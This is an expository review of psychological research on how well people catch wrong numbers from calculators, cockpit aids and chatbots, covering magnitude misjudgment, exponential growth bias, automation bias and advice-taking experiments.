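People who can judge the size of hundreds may misjudge billions. On a line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs 0.1% of the way along, almost at the left-hand end. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place large numbers on such lines. About half spaced the numbers correctly, and nearly all the others put a million roughly halfway along. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* puts the group that placed a million near the midpoint at about 35% of participants and notes that the samples were not very large.

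These people spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were equal steps. This puts 500 million at 75% of the way along the line, when the correct position is 50%. They weren't using a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. That scale would also put a million halfway, since a million is a thousand thousands and a billion is a thousand millions, but it would put 500 million at 95%.

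Someone who thinks this way could accept very large errors. Suppose a chatbot claims that a €5 million cycling scheme would use up half of a city's €1 billion budget. The true share is 0.5%, so the claim is too high by a factor of 100, but it wouldn't seem odd to a reader who feels that a million is half of a billion. The formula doesn't account for this problem, because it assumes that people perceive ratios correctly and are only unsure of the true value. With an s of 0.5, it predicts that a reader would almost always notice when millions have been confused with billions.

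Kreis and colleagues found no such difficulty. In their second experiment, they randomly gave half of the participants a line from 0 to 1,000 and the other half a line from 0 to 100 million, with every number multiplied by 100,000. The typical error was 6% of the number's value on the first line and 7% on the second. They offer two explanations. People may have mentally crossed out the zeros, turning 48.6 million back into 486. But Landy and his colleagues also used numbers that ended in zeros, and their participants still did worse with large numbers. Or the difficulty may not appear on a line that stops at 100 million, since Landy's went up to a billion.

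The second explanation fits well with the results of the confused half of Landy's participants, who were fairly accurate among the millions but went wrong when comparing millions with billions. On the line used by Kreis and colleagues, the endpoint and all but two of the 40 numbers were in the millions. People who picture thousands, millions and billions as a staircase could do well there, because almost every number was on the same step. If that is right, a reader can probably judge whether a country has 8 or 80 million inhabitants without special difficulty, but may make mistakes when an answer compares millions with billions. Such comparisons are common in public budgets and company accounts, so some researchers have tried restating large numbers in more familiar terms.

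Number-line tasks, however, are only indirect evidence about plausibility checks. Doing well on them takes a good sense of differences, whereas noticing that a number is ten times too large takes a sense of ratios. A participant who places every number correctly on a line up to a billion puts 1 million and 10 million at almost the same point. This may be one reason why Kreis and colleagues found that skill on the number line predicted so little about how well people estimated populations.

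### When intuition points the wrong way

Many people have a clear but mistaken idea of how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what €10,000 will be worth after 40 years at 5% interest. The first year's interest is €500, and 40 times that is €20,000, so a total of €30,000 sounds about right. The correct answer is about €70,400, because the interest also earns interest. This rough check would pass a wrong answer of €30,000 and might make the correct answer look like a mistake.

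If a user's guesses centre on €30,000 with an s of 0.25, she would object to the correct answer 30% of the time and to the wrong one only 5% of the time. If she then asks the chatbot to try again, she is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. More confidence makes this worse because she then objects to the correct answer more often.

People tend to expect a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage to grow by a fixed amount instead, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) examined this bias in the United States in the second half of March 2020, a month in which recorded infections there rose from a few dozen to 200,000. In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five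 days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. Someone who guessed this way could have found a correct figure suspiciously low early in the period and suspiciously high near the end.

Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues attribute to President Trump's statements playing down the virus. If they are right, some participants got their sense of size from a public source that was wrong, much as the hotel guest might get an idea of roofing prices from a chatbot.

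The third study makes it unlikely that ignorance of the growth rate is the whole explanation. Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. Five doublings in 15 days multiply the number by 32, whereas adding the original amount every three days would multiply it by only six. Half of the participants gave their forecast straight away. The others first estimated the number after three, six, nine and twelve days, and their final forecasts were 2.7 times as large. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from how they used it.

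In the second study, people also guessed the recent figures better after reading a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that cases were doubling every three days. They still underestimated the growth. Lammers and colleagues contrast this with the older experiments they review, in which the bias was hard to correct, and suggest that people were more receptive because the epidemic affected them personally. If they are right, a warning may be less helpful to someone reading about a pension she will draw in 40 years.

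The older experiments also found the bias with both abstract numbers and duckweed spreading over a pond. It persists when researchers pay people for accuracy, and among people with more mathematical training or relevant experience. Those who know least about exponential growth and consistently reason in straight lines are also especially confident in their forecasts. This is a problem for plausibility checks, because the people most likely to misjudge such a figure are also the least likely to doubt their judgment.

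Lammers and colleagues asked people for their own estimates and did not show them correct figures to accept or reject, so we can only infer that the bias causes false alarms. The inference is fairly safe if people judge a number by comparing it with what they expected. They might behave differently if a surprising number made them think again. For example, someone who sees €70,400 and remembers compound interest has learned something from the chatbot that she would have missed if she rejected every surprising number.

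### How researchers test numeracy

Numeracy is a broader skill than placing numbers on a line. To measure it within a few minutes, psychologists use a handful of questions about proportions and risks, such as whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 is the greater risk. Some experiments measure only speed at sums. Núñez-Peña and Suárez-Pellicioni gave two groups of students two minutes for 60 additions such as 6 + 67 + 38. Students in one group solved about 10, and those in the other solved about 13. Every question in these tests contains all the information needed to answer it.

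National surveys are longer and closer to daily life. The largest is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, the source of the wallpaper task. Its tasks include interactive calculators, charts and simple spreadsheets, according to the OECD's *Adult numeracy skills*. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* explains that the 2023 edition added some very simple tasks for people with weak skills, such as picking out the largest number in a set. These simple tasks come closest to directly testing the sense of magnitude.

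The survey places people and tasks on the same scale from 0 to 500, so that a score indicates which tasks a person can manage. OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the average results for people aged 16 to 65 in the participating OECD countries:

| Level | Score | Share of adults | What they can typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | under 176 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
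| 1 | 176–225 | 16.3% | Solve problems of one or two steps, including simple decimals and percentages |
| 2 | 226–275 | 30.6% | Carry out calculations of several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 276–325 | 30.6% | Decide how to use less explicit information and combine several conditions |
| 4 | 326–375 | 12.2% | Devise strategies for complex problems in unfamiliar settings |
| 5 | 376 or more | 1.7% | Judge whether a data set supports or refutes a claim |

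A quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below, with 10% in Japan and 56% in Chile. Evaluating even simple claims first appears in the description of Level 2, which suggests that many of these people would struggle to question a figure that takes some working out. The average score was 263, with 294 in Finland, 249 in the United States and 214 in Chile. But scores vary more within countries than between them. In the average country, the 90th and 10th percentiles are 144 points apart, compared with 80 points between the Finnish and Chilean averages. Even a chatbot used in only one country therefore has to serve people with very different skills.

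There is no sign of a general improvement in adults' skills. In 2023, 31% of adults were at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy, which the OECD counts as having low skills. Over about a decade, this share rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries with comparable data and fell significantly in only two, Denmark and Finland. Ageing and migration explain part of the rise. When the OECD adjusted for them, seven countries showed an improvement.

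### Numeracy and knowing the usual size

These figures measure only part of what people need to check a chatbot's numbers, so they are not the share of people who can do it. Consider a woman who pays about €100 a month for electricity and asks a chatbot what a household like hers pays in a year. It answers €120. To notice the error, she has to know her monthly bill and see that twelve of those come to far more than €120. Nearly every adult in the survey could probably do that one-step calculation, but the survey doesn't measure whether people know their bills. Someone at Level 1 who has just paid the bill would catch an error that a mathematician whose rent includes electricity might miss.

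If the chatbot had said €10 a month, she could have compared it with her bill without any arithmetic. Numeracy matters more when the figure comes in a less familiar form. For example, she might read that electricity costs a typical household 0.3% of its income. To compare this with her own bill, she has to work out her yearly bill, divide it by her yearly income and convert the result to a percentage. Multi-step problems like this are more typical of Level 2 or 3 than of Level 1, so a large minority of adults may be unable to make the comparison even if they know every number they need.

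People need only numeracy to catch an answer that contradicts itself, such as a budget whose total is smaller than one of its items. More often, numeracy only lets them apply what they already know to a new figure. The experiments by Kreis and colleagues support this only indirectly, because placing numbers on a line is just one part of numeracy and they tested a single subject. But they suggest that being good with numbers doesn't by itself give people knowledge of how large things are. Even mathematical training doesn't reliably keep people from misjudging exponential growth.

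The woman with the electricity bill might have an s of 0.05 for that bill, 0.5 for the population of Kenya and 2 for the weight of a cloud, and her score on a numeracy test would not show any of these values. A general test may still show who is more likely to compare a number with anything at all, and researchers have used rigged calculators to examine whether numerate people catch more errors. But to predict whether she will notice a particular mistake in her bill, it would probably be more useful to ask what she last paid for electricity than to ask her to rank two risks.

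## Experiments with faulty calculators and automated aids

Researchers have given people machines that secretly make mistakes to find out which errors they let pass while busy with something else. Numeracy tests don't measure this, because getting the number right is the whole task. Calculators work well in these experiments because people expect them to be right and the experimenter can choose the exact error factor.

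### A grandmother aged 60, then 114

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, ran three studies with 482 undergraduates at two American universities. The researchers told the students they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students worked through maths problems at their own pace on a computer with a simple on-screen calculator.

In the first study, half of the 240 students had a calculator that worked. The other half had one that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. In one of these problems, students had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. She was 52, but the faulty calculator showed 60. In the other, they had to work out the price of one credit hour if twelve cost $6,766. The answer is $563.83, but the calculator showed 648. Students who typed the problem in again got the same wrong answer.

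LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious of an answer if she typed in the whole problem at least twice, or saw the wrong result but entered the right one. They left out students who hadn't used the calculator on that problem, since these students never saw the error. Only 20 of 94 users were suspicious of the grandmother's age, and only 8 of 109 were suspicious of the price of a credit hour. Among students with a working calculator, fewer than 2% retyped the age problem and nobody retyped the credit-hour problem, so the suspicious students were probably reacting to the errors.

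The researchers then tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on 61 people, and only the largest made many more of them suspicious. The second study, with 120 new students, therefore used 120%. The calculator now gave the grandmother's age as 114 and the price of a credit hour as about $1,240. (The paper once prints her year of birth as 1945, but an age of 114 fits only 1942.) It also showed two answers of the wrong kind: −63 instead of 63 for −9 × −7, and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, which can't be more than 1. The third study repeated the second with 122 students and a prize for doing well.

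| Problem | Right answer | Study 1: suspicious users | Study 2: suspicious users | Study 3: suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Price of a credit hour | $563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | – | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | – | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

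For the third study, the paper gives 52.21% for the grandmother's age and 38.30% for the credit hour, but neither percentage matches the count printed beside it. The table uses percentages based on the counts instead. The 38.30% may be a copying mistake, since it matches the count for 0.5 × 0.9 (36 of 94).

The misprint may be the source of a figure in Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019), which reported that 47% of students showed no suspicion of the age of 114. The counts give 39% for the second study and 45% for the third, but subtracting the misprinted 52.21% from 100% leaves 47.79%.

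The simple formula doesn't fit these results well. If 21% of students object to an age that is 15% too high, their spread (s) should be about 0.05, and almost all of them should object to an age that is more than twice the correct one. Only 61% did. The two groups came from different universities, but a mixture of students within each group seems a more likely explanation. Some students more or less did the subtraction and could catch even the small error, while others didn't compare the answer with anything. Most of those who saw the price of a credit hour probably didn't compare it with anything either, although twelve hours at $1,240 would cost more than twice what the student had paid.

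The answer of 3.45 is nearly eight times too large, and about three-quarters of users in the second study accepted it. Overall, users found impossible answers no easier to catch than answers that were only too large. LaCour and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the problem mattered more than the kind of error.

### Why the wording mattered

Half of the students in each study read stories about the grandmother and the tuition fees. The other half read "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?" and a similar bare division problem. With the 15% error, the wording made no clear difference. With the 120% error, the odds of becoming suspicious were about eight times as high for students who read the stories.

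LaCour and colleagues also compared the studies with one another. Among students who saw only the bare sums, they found no reliable sign that an error of 120% aroused more suspicion than one of 15%, though the estimate is imprecise and some effect may exist. If larger errors are easier to notice mainly for people who know what the number stands for, then those people are relying largely on what they know about grandmothers, which lets them doubt that a woman born in 1942 was 114 in 1994 without subtracting anything.

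This is encouraging for chatbot users, because the numbers they get usually come with context. But the context helps only if they know it. Students were familiar with the subject of fees, but few had probably ever thought about the price of a single credit hour.

In all three studies, more numerate students were suspicious more often. The researchers measured numeracy with 28 questions, and in the second study each extra correct answer raised the odds of suspicion by about 13%. At that rate, a student would need about 18 more correct answers to match the effect of the concrete wording. Both estimates are rough, but they agree with the population experiments of Kreis and colleagues, in which knowledge of the subject predicted accuracy better than skill with numbers.

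Numerate students used the calculator as often as the others, even for the subtraction and −9 × −7. This exposed them to a risk they could easily have avoided, because a student who does the calculation in her head never sees the wrong number.

In the first study, half of the students had to wait four seconds for each result. They were no more suspicious than the rest, although the delay might be expected to prompt them to estimate the answer. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never made a rough estimate before calculating and seldom evaluated the result afterwards. They therefore assume that most suspicion arises automatically, when an answer happens to catch the student's attention.

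The prize in the third study was a $5 gift card for twelve students drawn from the top 15%. Students averaged 16.6 on the numeracy questions, compared with 14.4 in the earlier studies, so the prize may well have made them try harder. Suspicion did not reliably increase. A larger prize, or one for finding faults in the program, might have worked better. The researchers also compared separate groups of students and did not randomly assign who was offered a prize. Still, the result suggests that people can work harder on their sums without making more effort to check the machine.

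### Noticing, doubting and acting

A student counted as suspicious only if she completed all three steps of a plausibility check: she compared the answer with something, noticed the mismatch and acted on it. A student who thought the answer was odd but still typed in 114 therefore counted as unsuspicious.

As a third measure, the researchers invited students to write any feedback on their experience at the end. In the first study, only four of the 120 students with the faulty calculator wrote that they had doubted it, although at least 20 had overridden it or retyped a problem. The invitation did not mention the calculator, and many students may have blamed their own typing. In the second and third studies, 47 of 120 and 54 of 122 reported being suspicious, but those students went on using the calculator as often as before.

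Nobody had asked the students whether 60 was right. If asked whether 1,994 − 1,942 = 60, most would probably have said no. In the laboratory experiments on the split effect, people who knew they had to judge each sum easily rejected errors of similar size. The studies by LaCour and colleagues measure unprompted detection, so they can't show how many errors the same students would have caught if asked.

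A check can do little when the user shares the error, as a further question showed. Only seven of 120 students in the second study correctly simplified −5.25², which is negative because the minus sign, by the usual convention, applies after squaring. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25 and wrote down the positive result. They apparently thought that the two minus signs would cancel out, so a calculator that gave the correct negative answer would have looked faulty to them.

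### When people side with the machine

The students in these studies seldom had their own estimate to compare with the answer, but the participants in an older experiment did. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes how Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt (1980) rewired a calculator to give wrong answers and told students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates with it. They usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong.

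Craghead gives no error factors or percentages, so it isn't clear how absurd the answers were. But the experiment separates the last step of the check, interpreting a mismatch, from the others. Participants had both their estimate and the calculator's answer in front of them and compared the two, as the experimenters required. Their skill at estimating helped little because they drew the wrong conclusion from the mismatch. Reys used rigged calculators again in a 1984 project on teaching materials, and Glasgow and Reys did so in 1998 in *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students*. LaCour and colleagues cite both works as tests of how far highly numerate people defer to the machine.

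Many students also trust a calculator over their own work when nobody has tampered with it. McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013), in *What to Trust*, asked 111 American high-school students of advanced calculus to imagine that they had solved a problem by hand and that their graphing calculator gave a different answer. Sixty said they would trust the calculator, 39 would trust their own work, and 12 chose neither. Teachers' ratings of the students' ability did not predict their choice. One student, who claimed to be a confident calculator user, said they would try to change their written work to match the calculator's answer.

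In *My Answers Don't Match!*, McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2012) report seeing students do this even when the students knew the changes were mathematically wrong, but give no count of such cases.

Trusting the calculator is often sensible. More than half of the 111 students mentioned careless errors, and people make more mistakes on paper than calculators do. The question also didn't say how far apart the two answers were. A student might defer to the calculator if the answers were 41 and 43 but not if they were 41 and 4,100, so the survey measures general trust in calculators but provides little evidence about plausibility checks.

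Ordinary calculators sometimes give wrong answers. McCulloch and colleagues suggest that teachers have students enter (10¹⁵ + 3 − 10¹⁵) × 100. The answer is 300, but a calculator that keeps only 14 digits loses the 3 and shows 0.

### Missed events and false prompts in a simulated cockpit

The classic experiments on automation bias used cockpit aids, which mostly give people instructions rather than numbers to judge. In the best-known one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments (*Does automation bias decision-making?*). Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

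Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these on average, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave advice that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed this advice 65% of the time on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

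The aid was right about 94% of the time, but students on average put the figure at about 82%, so these errors did not come from a belief that it was almost perfect. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still helped students overall. Those who had it scored 88.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly (83.0 compared with 71.9) and about six fewer on the other twelve. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students did better, which is true of the events that the aid failed to announce but not of all 100.

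By these figures, each event the aid handled correctly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each one it got wrong took away about 0.52. If students behaved the same way at every level of reliability, the aid would stop helping when it failed on about one event in five. They would probably become more careful well before the aid became that unreliable. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't in a real cockpit.

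Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

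### Failing to look, or failing to believe

People who follow a false prompt may never look at the gauges, or they may look and still trust the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving everyone both pieces of information. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. In each of 18 versions of the story, the students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were and chose which engine to turn off.

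The experimenters scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and most students went with whichever source was more reliable. A similar story about an overheating car gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task followed false prompts because they failed to check the gauges, not because they discounted what the gauges showed.

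An imagined engine fire is very different from a real one, and people may reason more carefully when given the percentages. People may also look at a reading without taking it in, which is different from not looking at it or not believing it. Mosier and colleagues found in a study of airline pilots that some "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

The conclusion also seems to conflict with the 1980 experiment with a rigged calculator, in which people could see both their own estimates and the calculator's answers and accepted the calculator's. But they hadn't been told how reliable their estimates were, and had only a general belief that calculators are better at arithmetic. A chatbot user is in much the same position, because nobody tells her that her sense of roofing prices is right 80% of the time.

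The gauges also differed from plausibility checks in that they were always right and could be read at a glance. The hotel guest has to recall her walking speed, and she may recall it wrongly. Students often failed to check perfect gauges on the same screen, so people who must supply the comparison themselves may check even less often. However, a strange number might catch their attention in a way that a false prompt about a gauge does not.

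### Workload, reliability and accountability

The review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that people, experts as well as beginners, monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. People also have little reason to keep watching an aid that rarely fails. In experiments, they noticed more failures when an aid's reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

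In the flight task, the joystick kept the students occupied throughout. The calculator studies show that a heavy workload isn't necessary for people to miss a machine's errors, since those students had unlimited time and one problem in front of them. In both situations, checking the machine was not the main task.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student helped to monitor the instruments while doing multiplications. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect, nor did telling students that they must verify each one. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer false prompts (on average 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

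Holding people accountable for their decisions reduces many other biases, so researchers hoped it would also reduce automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable airline pilots were for their performance in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, cites a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The evidence is mixed, and feeling responsible may matter more than being formally told that you are.

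### How far people move towards a number

Experiments on advice-taking come closest to a plausibility check on a real-world quantity. Participants first write down their own estimate of, say, the year of a historical event. They then see someone else's estimate and give a final answer. Researchers can thus see what each person believed beforehand and calculate how much the advice moved her:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

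A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If the hotel guest expects an 80-minute walk, reads 14 minutes and settles on 60, the weight is 20/66, or about 0.3.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people generally gave their own opinion more weight than the advice. Those who knew more about the subject discounted the advice more. People also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate, as we would expect if they check advice for plausibility. Using the advice made their answers more accurate, though they would have gained more by giving it greater weight.

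Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, reported that people also gave little weight to advice close to their first estimate. Such advice mainly made them more confident in that estimate. People gave the most weight to advice at moderate distances and less to advice further out. More distant advice still tended to move their estimates further in absolute terms, because its weight fell more slowly than the distance grew.

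Someone who discounts a bad number instead of rejecting it can still end up with a large error. Suppose someone thinks her hallway needs eight litres of paint and a chatbot tells her 80. If she gives the chatbot's answer a weight of 0.3, she ends up at about 30 litres, nearly four times her own estimate. Even with a weight of 0.1, she would buy about 15. To be safe from a tenfold error, she has to reject the number as a mistake rather than give it partial weight.

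Average weights can hide this difference. The average is 0.3 if three people in ten adopt a number completely and the others ignore it, or if everyone moves 30% of the way toward it. Seven people have rejected the error in the first case, and nobody has in the second.

We can compare people's behaviour with what they ought to do. If her errors and the adviser's are independent and both follow bell curves centred on the truth, the best weight is:

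weight = s² / (s² + a²)

Here s is her own spread and a is the adviser's, both in powers of ten, and the weight applies to estimates on the same scale. If s is 0.5 and a is 0.1, she should give the advice a weight of 0.96. The formula doesn't include the distance between the two estimates, and a large gap mostly shows that her own guess was poor.

The distance between a person's own guess and the advice helps her judge the advice only if the adviser sometimes makes gross errors that don't fit the bell curve, like a misplaced decimal point. She should then accept most numbers almost entirely and reject the few that are too far from her guess to be explained by her own ignorance. People who gradually discount advice as it gets further from their guess give too little weight to good advice that differs moderately, and may give too much to a number that is wildly wrong. The experiments offer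 less evidence of the second mistake, because most advice in them was reasonable.

### Advice from an algorithm

People may rely more on the same number when they think a computer produced it. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Participants showed the same preference when forecasting how popular songs would be.

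The advice about the man's weight was accurate, so those who followed the algorithm more closely did better. The experiment doesn't show that they would also have accepted an absurd figure. But if people rely more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, however far it is from their own estimate, the label would make gross errors more harmful too.

The preference for the algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was people's own estimate rather than another person's. Professionals who made forecasts in their work gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

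These weights are much lower than we might expect from the cockpit experiments, in which students followed 65% of false prompts. One reason may be that people who have just written down an estimate can't overlook an answer that conflicts with it, and they may also want to defend it. In everyday use, however, people usually ask a chatbot for a number because they don't have one, and they read its answer before forming their own estimate.

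## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong answers

Since 2023, several research teams have studied what people do with a chatbot's answer when they need it for another task. The teams chose questions that a model got wrong or secretly told it to make mistakes. In other experiments, participants only had to judge the answers.

### A car with its seats up

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 online workers in the United States to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five rounds, they had to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length, counting the space with all the rear seats folded down. Some participants had an ordinary search engine, and the others had an AI search tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered without consulting the web.

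In the first four rounds, people with the AI tool chose the better car about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for people with the search engine. The AI group also took about half as long. In the fifth round, one of the cars was a Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. This made the roomier car look smaller, and 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of people with the search engine.

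Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, while the other 24 got a correct answer and chose the right one. Whether the answer was correct depended largely on how people worded the question. Among people who asked only one question, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the task, while those who got a correct answer tended to use their own words. After a wrong answer, nobody rephrased the question or asked about one of the cars separately, so nobody caught the error. With only 27 people, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 11%.

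This is less surprising than it sounds, because the answer was probably wrong by a factor of only about two. Folding down the rear seats roughly doubles the cargo space of a car like this. With a spread (s) of 0.5, the simple formula gives each person a 9% chance of objecting to such an error, which would be two or three people out of 27. Few people know how many cubic feet fit into a 4Runner. Participants could have doubted that it held less than its rival because it is a large car, but knowing that takes some interest in cars.

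People with the search engine read web pages that mostly gave the right figure, so they usually had no error to detect. The 93% therefore doesn't mean that they were more alert. The experiment shows what happens when an error reaches people, and also that the search engine let fewer errors through.

People using the AI tool and people using the search engine rated their results equally reliable, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5. This is consistent with the AI group not noticing anything wrong, though nearly half of that group had received a correct answer even in the last round.

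### Red figures

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a warning that showed a figure in red if the LLM had given it a probability of 50% or less. An LLM assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next. The experiment used GPT-3, an even older model, because GPT-3.5 did not provide these probabilities.

This time 120 workers each made three choices, the last of which involved the 4Runner. In that round, 26% of those who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw doubtful figures in red and 58% of those who also saw the other figures in green.

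The colours helped by getting people to ask further questions. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison at once, 15 of the 31 who had the colours asked a useful further question in the last round, compared with 5 of 24 in the round before, when the answer was right. Among those with plain text, 2 of 19 did so in each round.

When a figure is shown in red, users can see that something may be wrong even if they have no idea how much fits into a car. They still have to act on the warning, and more than 40% of those who were shown the colours chose the wrong car anyway.

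However, the experiment's design favoured the colour-coded warnings. Spatharioti and colleagues had supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last round, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake. The warning also works only if the model assigns low probabilities to its errors. If it assigns a high probability to a wrong figure, the figure won't appear in red and may even appear in green.

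It matters little that both models are long out of date, or that a current chatbot can look up a car's dimensions, when the question is whether people notice such an error. It may matter more that the experiments took place in spring 2023, when few people had much experience with AI search. Participants were also choosing a car for an imaginary business and earned nothing extra for choosing correctly, so some may not have cared which one they picked.

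### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that have a number as the answer and tempt people to give the wrong one. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. (Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles, as many people know the originals.)

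A reader has to do the sum to catch an error like this. A plausibility check can't catch it, because ten cents is about the right size and is also the reader's own first guess.

In the first study, 121 people in a laboratory solved the puzzles alone, and 238 had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

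| | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it four times out of five. This rate overstates the harm, because people without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer. Someone who thinks of 10 cents, asks the chatbot and reads "10 cents" would have given that wrong answer anyway. The follow rate includes her along with people who would have worked out 5 cents on their own.

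Shaw and Nave randomly assigned people to answer questions with or without a chatbot, so the group without one shows how the others would have done alone. Using a chatbot that gave wrong answers reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a fall of 14.3 percentage points. This fall counts only people who would have answered correctly alone but were misled by the chatbot.

When the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on 52.8% of puzzles and followed it 79.8% of those times, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles. If these cases account for the whole 14.3-point fall in accuracy, people would have answered about a third of them correctly without the chatbot and the rest incorrectly.

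The fall in accuracy understates the harm to people who asked the chatbot, because it is an average over all the puzzles, including the nearly half on which people never opened the chat. If they did as well on those puzzles as people without a chatbot, accuracy on the rest fell by about 27 points.

In the same comparison, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points. By these figures, the chatbot would raise people's overall accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time. That assumes people would keep consulting it as often, which seems unlikely with a chatbot that inaccurate.

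Average confidence was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among those without, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot. Someone who would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot may still be worse off if it has convinced her that she needn't check.

### Haste, money and feedback

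In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others as long as they liked. Those who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), although the limit made people worse at solving puzzles alone (32.6% correct instead of 46.9%). People also let errors pass in the calculator experiments, even when they had plenty of time.

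The third study, with 450 people online, tested motivation. Half of the participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Each participant solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
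| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 11.7 | 18.7 |

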